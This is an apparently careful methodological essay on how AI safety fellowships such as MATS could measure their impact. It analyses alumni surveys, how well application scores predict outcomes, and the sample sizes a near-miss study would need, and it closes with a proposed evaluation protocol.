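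Kidd's point about mentors is the strongest of the three, and the replies hardly dealt with it. It rules out a central lottery that assigns fellows to mentors, but not a lottery within each mentor's own list. A mentor with one place could name two applicants they would be about equally happy to supervise and let a draw decide between them. Mentors with a clear favourite would admit that person, and nobody would have to supervise a fellow they had not chosen. If 40 mentors agreed, there would be 40 pairs, each with one winner and one loser from the same list. Some losers might get in through another mentor, which would reduce the first stage but not bias the comparison. However, the estimate would cover only the applicants about whom mentors were undecided.

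The audit favours comparing people just above and just below the bar in past cohorts, since this would disturb no mentor and make no cohort worse. How much a lottery would add depends on the same disagreement about how noisy the rankings are. If rankings near the bar are mostly noise, mentors lose little from a lottery, but near misses from past rounds are almost as good a comparison group as lottery losers. If the rankings are informative, near misses are a poorer comparison group and a lottery adds more, but mentors also lose more from it.

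## What AI safety fellowships have measured and how their selection scores behave

The audit that started the argument about MATS covered 17 AI safety talent programmes, from research fellowships to introductory courses. Its author, a professional evaluator with no stake in any of them, used AI to search for each programme's published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
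|---|---|
| Any comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomisation | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Checking the figures helps catch invented numbers, but not reports that the search missed. The audit also doesn't cover unpublished work. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. Still, no one who replied pointed to a published comparison that the audit had missed.

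None of the programmes had published evidence on displacement either. The closest evidence the audit found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. This is some evidence that the charity changed who got the job, though the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good.

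The audit proposes that programmes use their existing application scores to identify people on either side of the cutoff, then look up what happened to them. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data. In the discussion, the author added that evaluators should publish their definitions and planned analysis in advance, and that whoever classifies the outcomes should not know who was a fellow. Someone would first have to remove any mention of the fellowship from people's profiles. Relying on public profiles may also slightly favour fellows, who are more likely to describe an ambiguous job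 as AI safety.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. In it, ML4Good reports a response rate and a cost per outcome, and tries to account for people who didn't reply. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

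Someone who had worked with ML4Good also pointed out that not every programme fills a fixed number of places. Some admit everyone above an absolute standard, so they take 15 people in a round with 15 good applicants and 25 in a round with 25. A fixed standard avoids the shifting funding cutoff that complicated the NIH studies, but reviewers who know the standard in advance can more easily tamper with scores.

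### Asking alumni what would have happened otherwise

The programmes that mention the counterfactual at all ask participants about it. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to those who had, which would make it about 38 people. The survey gives no information about the roughly 85 alumni who did not reply.

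The main difficulty is that "possibly" is vague. Suppose the 78% divides evenly between the two answers, and that "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance. Then about 35% of the publications would not exist without MATS. If respondents meant 40% and 90% instead, the figure would be 51%. Publishing the two answers separately would narrow this range, and asking respondents for a percentage would narrow it further.

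Even a precise answer would only be a guess about Y0, the outcome without the fellowship. Alumni know some things that bear on it, such as whether they had another offer, already had the idea for the paper, or met their co-author on the programme. They don't know whether another fellowship would have taken them, or whether they would have met a different co-author a few months later. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. An alumnus can be well placed to judge that if the founders met there, but has much less evidence about whether somebody else would have started a similar organisation.

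Participants can more easily say what they would have done immediately instead of the programme. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned it with a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. People could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% would have considered independent alignment research, with or without a mentor. They might well have done research anyway, so the programme's effect on them lies in how good the research was or what it led to.

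The 2024 survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The audit cites this as a sign that MATS selects people who would have entered the field regardless. That may be right, but people would also work unpaid for a programme they expected to change their careers, so the finding is consistent with either a large or a small effect.

A later survey, from 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answers were research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21), according to MATS. These figures come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process whose text sometimes disagrees with its tables. Here the text ranks connections and CVs ahead of skills, but the tables are the better guide. The survey answers can help researchers decide what to test. For example, if references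 matter a lot, fellows should do better with employers who know the mentors.

MATS suggests reading the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. This caution is sensible, but the survey isn't a true upper bound because fellows can also give the programme too little credit, for example if they never learn that a mentor's private recommendation got them a job.

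An outside evaluation can still depend on the same kind of evidence. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams, commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The assessment combined a survey with tracking of participants and estimated that 5 to 10% plausibly become AI safety researchers. It also noted that the camp draws people already interested in the field, so some who seem to have entered through the camp may not have needed it.

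### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The analysis of MATS's selection process, which MATS dated 10 May 2026, contains more detail about applicants than any of the 17 programmes' impact claims. The summer 2026 round was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each group of mentors to do it. The table comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

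| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or otherwise considered further by a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 | 2.9% |

A language model did the first screen as well as the later grading. For the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants selected, MATS weighted the grades to give a composite score:

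composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first reduced the research grade by 15% if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the mentors' work, and by 40% if it was distant. Applicants who reached the final stage chose which mentors to apply to. Everyone on a mentor's ranked list received either an offer or a place on the waiting list, so the 63 people on the waiting list are the obvious choice for the near-miss group.

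The composite therefore strongly influenced, but did not fully determine, who reached the mentors, and the mentors decided who got in. Among empirical applicants, nearly everyone in the top fifth by composite reached the final stage, as did 58% of the next fifth and 16% of the bottom fifth. Some applicants in the bottom fifth had presumably qualified through another track, and MATS also advanced some people as special cases.

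MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 pool, had applied before, so some near misses from one round will become fellows in a later one. An evaluator has to keep them in the comparison group, for the reason given in the discussion of the ERC study, even though this makes the two groups' experiences more alike.

### How well the scores predict

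MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (a "stream" is a mentor or group of mentors) measures prediction by AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

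Among 791 empirical applicants at the final stage, the composite had an AUC of 0.68 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.72). This means that in a pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score about two times in three. If scores are roughly normal, ranked applicants averaged about 0.65 standard deviations higher than the rest. The shares in MATS's table imply that mentors ranked 29% of finalists from the top fifth of the empirical pool and about 5% of those from the bottom fifth. The composite clearly helps predict which applicants mentors rank, but mentors still passed over most of the high scorers.

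The AUC was 0.82 in the whole empirical pool of 1,683. That figure is partly circular, because people with low scores often never reached a mentor who could have ranked them, so MATS prefers the lower figure.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme, averaged over domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, rather than mentors' decisions to rank people, which are not evidence of how those people will perform. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet, so the analysis covers three earlier cohorts, which MATS selected differently. In regressions, coding tests, education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (R²).

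The cohorts contained only 57, 67 and 55 fellows, and a regression with several predictors always explains some of the variation by chance. The two later regressions seem to have had between seven and nine predictors. Even if none of these were related to the ratings, R² would average between 0.11 and 0.17. Adjusted R², the usual correction for this, is almost zero in the first cohort, about 0.25 in the second and about 0.13 in the third.

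Predictions of later publication look better, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* But MATS fitted and tested each model on the same small group, which inflates the AUCs, and the interval for a cohort of 21 ran from 0.56 to 0.97. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest single predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications, so alumni publication counts partly reflect habits fellows had before the program. The counts also depend heavily on how long fellows have had to publish. In one cohort, 26 of 42 fellows had published after about two years, while in a later one, 12 of 87 had published after about six months.

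### Why scores look worse among the people admitted

All the studies of mentor ratings and publications cover only fellows. Selection removes most applicants with low scores, and a score cannot explain much if nearly everyone has a similar one. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height predicts who can play professional basketball, but it is a weak predictor of which professionals are best, because almost all of them are tall.

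The size of the distortion is easy to calculate when a programme admits strictly by score. Let ρ be the correlation between score and later performance among all applicants, and u the standard deviation of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the standard deviation in the whole pool. If both measures are normally distributed, the correlation among those admitted is approximately

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

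For a programme that takes the top tenth of applicants, u is 0.41. A score with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would then have a correlation of only 0.23 among fellows, and R² would fall from 25% to about 5%. MATS did not admit people strictly by any one score, so this formula does not apply exactly. But its low R² values would be expected even if the application features separated strong applicants from weak ones fairly well.

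Range restriction may also help explain a finding that MATS calls a paradox. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got into three cohorts, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

Suppose that coding and research skill are unrelated among applicants and matter equally for performance, and that the programme admits the top tenth on the sum of the two. Someone who gets in with a poor coding result must then be unusually good at research, so the two skills become negatively related among fellows. This is the collider bias that appeared in the studies of reapplication. If the sum has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, coding alone would have a correlation of 0.35 among applicants and only 0.09 among fellows. With 60 fellows the standard error is about 0.13, so an analyst would probably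 not detect a relationship. The MATS result could mean that the coding test is useless, but a useful test could produce much the same result. There may still be good reasons to drop the test, such as the burden on applicants.

### Weak prediction and low reliability

The scores' weak predictive power is not enough to show that admission near the cutoff is close to random, though the audit argues along these lines. It cites a senior researcher who looked back at ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that they had changed by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37, on a ten-point scale. That spread is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the ratings themselves varied. The correlation between the earlier and later ratings was about 0.77 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, but only about 0.5 if it was 1.4 points. The junior researchers may also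 have changed in the meantime.

Reliability, in the sense used for noisy scores earlier, concerns whether a second scoring of the same applications would give the same result. Prediction also depends on whether the score measures the right thing, and on how noisy the outcome is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

The share of variation in mentors' ratings that a selection score explains (R²) does not show whether the programme would admit the same people if it repeated its review. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. A score with a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.5 with performance would explain 11% of the variation in ratings, and so would a score with a reliability of 0.4 and a true correlation of 0.75. A repeated review would admit mostly the same people using the first score, but many of them would not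 get in again using the second.

A language model applying a fixed rubric could easily be of the first kind, with highly repeatable grades that predict performance only modestly.

For MATS, noise in the mentors' rankings matters more, since these rankings determined who received an offer. No reliability figure for them has been published. Comparing mentors who reviewed the same applicant would give some indication, but mentors can disagree because they value different skills, not only because their judgements are noisy. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, who study the inner workings of AI models, put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. A manager in the audit's discussion suggested an easy way to check for such differences: ask recent reviewers to write down separately what they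 were scoring, then compare their answers.

### Two student fellowships that tested their scores

Student groups at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE) ran introductory fellowships on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. These were discussion courses rather than research posts, but both groups were unusually frank in publishing tests of their own selection.

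The Yale organisers noticed that some people who barely got in later became very involved. They ranked the fellows in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by later engagement, from dropping out of the course to becoming president of the group. The rank correlations between engagement and interview scores were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers decided to admit everyone above a basic standard and tentatively advised other groups to stop being selective.

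Readers objected that the test included only admitted applicants. The organisers answered that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The small sample is at least as serious a problem. Each cohort had about 15 fellows, so the intervals around the correlations were very wide, for example from −0.37 to 0.69 in autumn 2019. Pooling all four cohorts gives a correlation of roughly −0.05, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.2. Because around half of those interviewed got in, a correlation of 0.2 among fellows could correspond to nearly 0.4 among everyone interviewed. The data therefore don't show that the scores were worthless, though the organisers may well have been right to save the interviewers' time.

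They could not repeat the test on rejected applicants because they knew of only about three who had ever become involved in the group, and all of them had applied again and completed the fellowship. The fellowship may have had a large effect, or rejection may have put people off the group. Engagement with the group may also have been a poor outcome to choose, since the fellowship was the usual way into it.

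At LSE, the total application score had no relationship with engagement but predicted a combined measure of performance (R² of about 0.35). Interview scores best predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions, but some agreement is expected because the interviews were themselves group discussions and facilitators judged both. When the organisers replaced the total with its six components, R² rose to 0.69, and they suggested basing admission almost entirely on the interview. That suggestion is probably too confident, because the reported significance levels suggest that the regression included only about ten fellows, if the organisers used standard tests. With so few fellows, six irrelevant predictors would explain about two-thirds of the variation by chance.

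The LSE group also compared the people it admitted with those it rejected, which none of the 17 audited programmes had done. Those admitted had a 35% greater chance of engaging with the group during the term. After the organisers adjusted for interview and written scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.76), and they concluded that the fellowship had probably not caused it. But when scores decide admission, a single small cohort is not enough to separate the effect of the fellowship from that of the score, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a fairly large one.

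## Whether a near-miss study of an AI safety fellowship could detect an effect

MATS is much larger than the LSE fellowship and kept better records, so it is a good test of whether an AI safety fellowship could run a near-miss study on its own. The evaluator first has to choose which of MATS's selection decisions to treat as the cutoff.

### Finding the decision that matters

MATS has a numerical composite score for every applicant, which would be convenient for a near-miss comparison, but the score only controlled entry to the final stage, where mentors made their own choices. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had reached that stage by the regular route. If those 14 are typical of people who only just got through, reaching the final stage made almost no difference to the chance of a place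 for applicants near the cutoff.

However, these 14 people are probably not typical. Their composite scores averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the applicants rejected at the gate averaged 1.78. They must have reached the final stage for some reason other than their scores, perhaps because they had also applied through another track. The analysis gives the gate's cutoff as 0.00, which cannot be right, so an evaluator would need the original admission records. With so few people, the true rate could also be as high as 23%.

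Larger groups give a better estimate. According to MATS, 58% of applicants in the second-highest fifth of the empirical pool reached the final stage and mentors ranked 8.4% of that fifth, or about one in seven of those who got through. In the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth of finalists, 30% of the third-lowest tenth and 2% of the fourth-lowest, which contradicts the text's description of a floor below which they ranked almost nobody. Across the lowest four tenths together, mentors ranked 14%, again about one in seven. About 73% of the empirical applicants whom mentors ranked got offers, so reaching the final stage gave applicants in these groups roughly a 10% chance of a place.

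That first stage is too weak to use. If the fellowship raises someone's chance of working in AI safety by 10 percentage points, the share of applicants working in the field would rise by only 1 point at the gate. Even a randomised comparison would need about 78,000 people to detect a 1-point difference. Some applicants also advanced without passing the gate. MATS advanced 14 because of their coding test results, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors also ranked eight of 14 applicants who had failed the second stage but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process.

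### Pooling the mentors' lists

The mentors' rankings are therefore the better cutoff. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 mentors or mentor groups who each ranked at least five people. The lists have between 5 and 24 names, with a median of 7. A list of seven is too short to study alone, so an evaluator has to pool the lists, as the ERC study did, by centring each on its last offer. If a mentor ranked seven people and the top five got offers, the fifth is the narrowest winner and the sixth is the nearest miss.

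Howell (2019) pooled lists this short in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a study of the department's grants to small firms. The study covered more than 4,500 firms in competitions that averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. She found that the first, smaller grant raised employment by about 19%. A separate office set the number of awards, and the officials who ranked applicants did not know it, so they could not deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff. MATS mentors presumably know roughly how many fellows they can supervise, which makes their rankings easier to manipulate. For the larger follow-up grant, Howell had too few applicants per competition to adjust for rank, so she compared winners with losers directly and warned that this could overstate the grant's effect.

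Combining short lists can itself introduce bias. *Multi-Cutoff RD Designs with Observations Located at Each Cutoff* (Fort, Ichino and colleagues, 2022) considers programmes in which the last person admitted defines the cutoff. On a list with two places, that person is exactly at the cutoff and only one winner is above it. Lists with few places therefore supply too few winners just above the cutoff relative to near misses just below it. If mentors with few places attract stronger applicants, the pooled near misses will be stronger than the pooled winners, even if every list is fair.

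The remedy is to compare applicants only with others on the same list, then average the differences across lists. Fort and colleagues found this method the safest and usually more precise. Pooling applicants by rank without these within-list comparisons worked badly unless the lists were very long.

The 25 lists contain 206 names, but mentors ranked only 189 people in the whole round, so some people are on more than one list. An applicant just below one mentor's cutoff may get a place with another mentor. The evaluator should still keep that person on both lists and account for the repetition when calculating the margin of error.

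### Late offers from the waiting list

When someone declines an offer, the programme can offer the place to the next person on the waiting list. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2015), in *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists*, show that comparing everyone who ever got an offer with everyone who never did is then biased, even if a lottery sets the order of the list. Offers stop once the places are full, so the last person to get one is always someone who accepted. In their example, five people compete for three places, and one of them would decline. Averaged over every possible order, 85% of the people who get offers are willing to take part, compared with 80% of those who get none.

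They correct for this by giving less weight to people who accept, but the correction needs at least two places on each list, and many MATS mentors take only one fellow. In one earlier round, the median fellow shared a mentor with only one other fellow, according to Filan's report for MATS on how it chose its mentors. A simpler solution is to group people by whether they got an offer in the first round, whatever happened afterwards. This is less precise, but accepting or declining an offer doesn't change anyone's group.

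The design is then fuzzy. Suppose 95% of people with first-round offers and 15% of those on the waiting list take part. A first-round offer then raises participation by 80 percentage points (the first stage), so the study needs about 1.56 (1/0.8²) times as many people as it would if everyone followed the first-round decision. MATS's published total of 126 offers does not separate first-round offers from later ones. If it includes later ones, some of the near misses are counted among the 126.

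### How many people the study needs

Suppose for now that MATS's 126 offers all went out in the first round, that everyone accepted, and that none of the 63 people on the waiting list got in. If a lottery had decided who got the offers, the minimum detectable effect would be

2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/126 + 1/63))

where p is the share who would work in AI safety anyway. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of finding the effect. If p is 50%, the result is about 22 percentage points. Even a randomised trial of this size would probably miss an effect of 10 or 15 points.

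A cutoff study also has to separate the effect of admission from that of rank, which requires a larger sample. With two winners for every near miss, IES gives sample-size multipliers of 2.46 for normally distributed scores and 2.97 for uniformly distributed scores, such as ranks. (The multipliers of 2.75 and 4.00 apply to an even split.) The detectable effect grows with the square root of the multiplier, to between 34 and 37 percentage points. For the study to detect an effect, the fellowship would have to raise the share working in AI safety from 50% to at least 84%.

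The table gives the number of people needed to detect smaller effects, with two winners for every near miss. The last column divides the cutoff study's total by the 189 people in one MATS round. "Leading" means leading independent research, which 5% of applicants are assumed to do without the fellowship.

| Effect to detect | Lottery | Cutoff study | MATS rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety: 50% to 70% | 220 | 540 to 660 | 3 to 4 |
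| Working in AI safety: 50% to 60% | 880 | 2,170 to 2,620 | 12 to 14 |
| Leading: 5% to 10% | 870 | 2,140 to 2,590 | 12 to 14 |
| Leading: 5% to 7% | 4,710 | 11,600 to 14,000 | 61 to 74 |

An even split between admitted and rejected applicants would not help a cutoff study much. To detect a 10-point effect on employment, a lottery would need about 785 people and a cutoff study would need between 2,160 and 3,140. IES explains that an even split makes a lottery more efficient but also raises the ratio of the cutoff study's required sample to the lottery's, so the two changes largely cancel out.

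A study of one MATS round could detect only a very large effect on the rare outcome, leading research. Even with a lottery, the fellowship would have to raise the share who lead research from 5% to about 17% for the study to detect the effect. With a cutoff design, it would have to raise the share to between 26% and 29%. Yet an increase from 5% to 7%, or two more research leaders for every 100 fellows, might easily justify the programme's cost.

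Some of the assumptions behind these totals are optimistic. The first stage of 80 points would raise the number of people the cutoff study needs to detect a 10-point effect from 2,170–2,620 to 3,400–4,100. Discarding applicants far from the cutoff would raise it further. *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives an example in which a randomised trial needs 264 firms, while a cutoff study with a first stage of 60 points and a multiplier of 9 needs 6,568.

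Good records of applicants' backgrounds would reduce the number of people the study needs. If they explained half the variation in outcomes, the study would need only half as many people. Application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in MATS mentors' ratings, after correction for chance, so a reduction of 10 to 25% is more realistic.

A near-miss study of MATS would be unusually small. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2022) cites a survey of 110 regression discontinuity studies in economics. Their median sample was 21,561, and only three had fewer than 500 observations. The paper proposes measuring a study's size by the number of people within a standard distance of the cutoff, where the distance depends on the spread of the scores and the sample size. If the 189 people had normally distributed scores on a single scale, about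 43 would be within that distance.

Including past rounds would help somewhat. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 7,022 completed applications over the five rounds up to summer 2026, with between 878 and 2,210 in each. If mentors ranked the same share of applicants in every round, they ranked about 600 people in total. If those rankings still exist, a cutoff study of all 600 could detect an effect of about 19 to 21 points.

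Pooling programmes makes a larger difference. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. With one near miss for every two fellows, one year of data would cover 3,000 to 3,750 people, although some would be counted more than once. That is about enough to detect a 10-point effect. The result would be an average across programmes, so it would be weak evidence about any particular one.

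### What a single round could still show

One round could be useful if the evaluator doesn't adjust for rank. The simple difference between winners and near misses on the same lists has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 after adjustment. This difference is biased, but the bias should favour the fellowship because mentors presumably rank better candidates higher. If winners and near misses did equally well, the confidence interval would run from about −15 to 15 points. A benefit of more than 15 points over what the near misses did instead would then be unlikely, because removing the bias would only lower the estimate.

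A positive result would be much harder to interpret. With a standard error of 13 points, only an estimate above about 26 points would be statistically significant. If the true effect is 10 points, the study has about a 12% chance of producing a significant result, and a significant positive estimate would be at least 2.6 times the true effect. A programme that published only its significant results would greatly exaggerate its effect.

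Comparing only the last person offered a place with the first person turned down makes the usual checks impossible, according to a post on the World Bank blog, because the evaluator cannot tell a jump at the cutoff from an ordinary trend. Keeping two or three people on each side, where the list is long enough, would allow at least a rough check.

### Near misses who join another fellowship

Rejected applicants can apply to other fellowships. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. About 12% had done one before and 11% afterwards. Everyone in the sample had got into a fellowship, so the figures don't measure how often near misses find another. But near misses have more reason to look for one, and they were strong enough to come close to admission.

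Many also reapply to the same programme. Of the 188 people whom MATS mentors ranked and who said whether they had applied before, 86 (46%) had, compared with 26% of the whole applicant pool. MATS did not record how close they had come to admission in earlier rounds. If many had been near misses, a good share of today's near misses will become fellows within a year or two.

A near-miss study estimates how much a fellowship adds over what near misses do instead, which may be another fellowship. Suppose 40% of applicants would work in AI safety without any fellowship and 60% would after any fellowship. If half the near misses join another fellowship, 50% of all near misses will work in the field. Admitted applicants will then be only 10 percentage points ahead, although any fellowship raises the chance by 20 points compared with none.

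The 10-point gain is closer to what a funder needs when deciding whether to add a few places at one programme, while the 20-point effect matters more for judging fellowships as a group. An evaluator could estimate the 20-point effect by dividing the 10-point gap by the 50-point difference in the share who did any fellowship, but only if all fellowships are equally effective. The evaluator should at least record what each near-miss applicant did instead.

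Neither figure would show whether the field gained researchers, since winners may take jobs that near misses would have filled. One proposal from the discussion of the audit of AI safety programmes is to ask hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who else was in the final group and what the managers would have done if the fellow had not applied. This short survey would also show how much time fellowships save employers by screening candidates. Near misses can also benefit from fellows, for example by working at an organisation that a fellow founded.

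### Following people without relying on a survey

Programmes can ask new applicants for consent with a checkbox on the application form. The evaluator should replace names with codes and publish only group results.

Relying on public profiles can create a false effect if it is easier to tell that fellows work in AI safety than that near misses do. Suppose half of each group works in AI safety, and the evaluator can tell this from the profiles of 90% of those fellows and 80% of those near misses. The recorded shares would be 45% and 40%, a gap of 5 points even though the true shares are equal. Searching equally hard for everyone and sending a short survey to a random sample from both groups would show how large the problem is.

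The definition of AI safety work also matters. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in the field, but judged cases by eye without a formal definition. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the explicitly safety-focused teams. People can disagree about whether these alumni count as successes, so the evaluator should publish a definition in advance that settles the question.

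### Exceptional fellows and absolute standards

Someone who had worked with ML4Good argued that a near-miss study would measure the wrong people. In this person's experience, the main reason to run a cohort of 15 is its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. These three would have been far above the cutoff, so the study would not compare them with rejected applicants.

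Another commenter raised a similar concern, and the audit's author answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may change least for them. This is plausible, but a small change for someone exceptional can still be worth more than a large change for someone else. Suppose a fellowship raises one person's chance of a career worth 100 units from 80% to 85%, and another's chance of a career worth 5 units from 30% to 50%. The expected gain is 5 units for the first person and only 1 unit for the second, even though the fellowship changed the first person's chances much less.

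A near-miss study cannot measure the benefit to exceptional people, whether or not reviewers can recognise them in advance. If reviewers are good at this, the exceptional people are all far from the cutoff. If they are bad at it, some will be close to the cutoff, but at a rate of 5%, a round with 63 near misses would include only about three. The evidence on how well they do this is mixed. The critic who had worked with ML4Good could not recall anyone from the bottom of the ratings turning out to be among the best, but in the retrospective ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two strongest performers had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Detailed histories of the most successful alumni, with evidence from co-founders and employers, would be more informative, although they would still involve guessing what would have happened without the fellowship.

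A near-miss study can also work for programmes that admit everyone above an absolute standard. The cutoff doesn't have to be arbitrary, but people just above and just below it must have similar prospects, as the critic thought the 15th and 16th candidates usually did. The evaluator should check the scores, because the best rejected applicant might be far below the standard in a weak round. If the standard and the scoring stay the same, the evaluator can combine raw scores from several rounds, which is simpler than combining ranked lists. The programme could also use the result to decide whether to lower its standard slightly.

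However, scoring may drift as reviewers change. One hiring manager in the discussion described a recruitment round that failed because the panel members disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and their combined scores hid the disagreement. Having current reviewers rescore a few old applications would detect drift in the scoring.

### Getting people into the field sooner

Kidd says that MATS's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get there. In its 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. A study that only checks where people work after two years could miss this acceleration.

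The date of a person's first full-time role in AI safety is often public, so an evaluator can measure speed directly. People who never find such a role have no start date, and leaving them out would repeat the mistake of studying only those who stay. It is better to count the months each person spends in the field during the first 24 months after the decision, with zero for those who never enter. Here are some invented figures for the share working in the field:

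| Months after the decision | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Near misses | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

After 24 months there is no difference. But if the shares change steadily between these dates and nobody leaves, winners have worked in the field for an average of 10.2 months and near misses for 7.2, so the fellowship has added three months of work per person.

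A cutoff study would need about 630 to 760 people to detect this three-month gain, or three to four rounds the size of MATS's. That is far fewer than the 2,170 to 2,620 needed to detect a 10-point effect on employment, mostly because three months is a large effect. Detecting a one-month gain would take nine times as many people.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the fellowship counts as work in the field. Counting it automatically credits fellows with several months of work, and more if they stay for an extension. Excluding it may make them seem slow to enter the field, because they are busy with the programme at first. The main analysis should exclude it, since the aim is to learn what the fellowship leads to. A second analysis could include extensions, because a fellow who stays for another year may be doing much the same work as an employee.

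### Reporting a result that is not significant

One commenter worried that a small study would find nothing significant and that people would conclude the programme doesn't work. Another replied that this would be a misinterpretation. To conclude that an effect is too small to matter, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a range of negligible effects. With a standard error of 13 points, the interval is about 51 points wide, so a single round could not show that the effect was between −5 and 5 points.

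The same commenter suggested Bayesian reporting, which starts with a stated range of beliefs about the effect and updates it with the data. Suppose a funder expects an effect of about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and thinks the programme is worth its cost if the effect exceeds 5. The funder's initial probability that the programme is worth its cost is then 69%. If one round gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of 13, that probability falls only to 56%. The same estimate from a pooled study of 2,600 people, with a standard error of about 3.6, would lower it from 69% to 13%.

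This is a better summary than "not significant" because it shows how much the funder should change their mind. But it cannot make up for missing data, and someone who started with different beliefs would get a different answer. The evaluator should therefore publish the initial beliefs before running the analysis, and also show results for a sceptic and an enthusiast.

### A protocol

Fellowship programmes should run the study jointly, with about 2,000 people who got first-round offers and 1,000 near misses. Recruiting that many would take about two years if programmes with half the field's fellows took part.

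1. Each mentor or committee ranks the applicants it would accept before the programme tells it how many places it has. Programmes with an absolute standard fix it in advance and keep every score. Mentors who cannot choose between two people for their last place let the programme draw lots.
2. The programme records each first-round offer, each later offer, and who took part. Applicants give consent on the application form.
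3. Before anyone collects outcomes, the evaluator publishes the definitions and planned analysis, and checks the sample size with the actual scores. The software described in *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026) can do this.
4. The main outcome is the number of months of full-time AI safety work in the 24 months after the decision, not counting the fellowship. The evaluator also records whether each person works in the field at 24 months, what they have published, whether they lead research, and which other fellowships they did.
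5. Researchers look up everyone in the same way, whether or not they were admitted. Two people who don't know who got an offer classify the outcomes.
6. The evaluator compares people with first-round offers to near misses on the same list, adjusting for rank, earlier publications and previous applications. Anyone who declines, gets in later or joins another programme stays in their original group.
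7. The report gives the simple difference, the adjusted difference and the effect on those who took part, with intervals and Bayesian probabilities. The programmes publish it whatever it finds.

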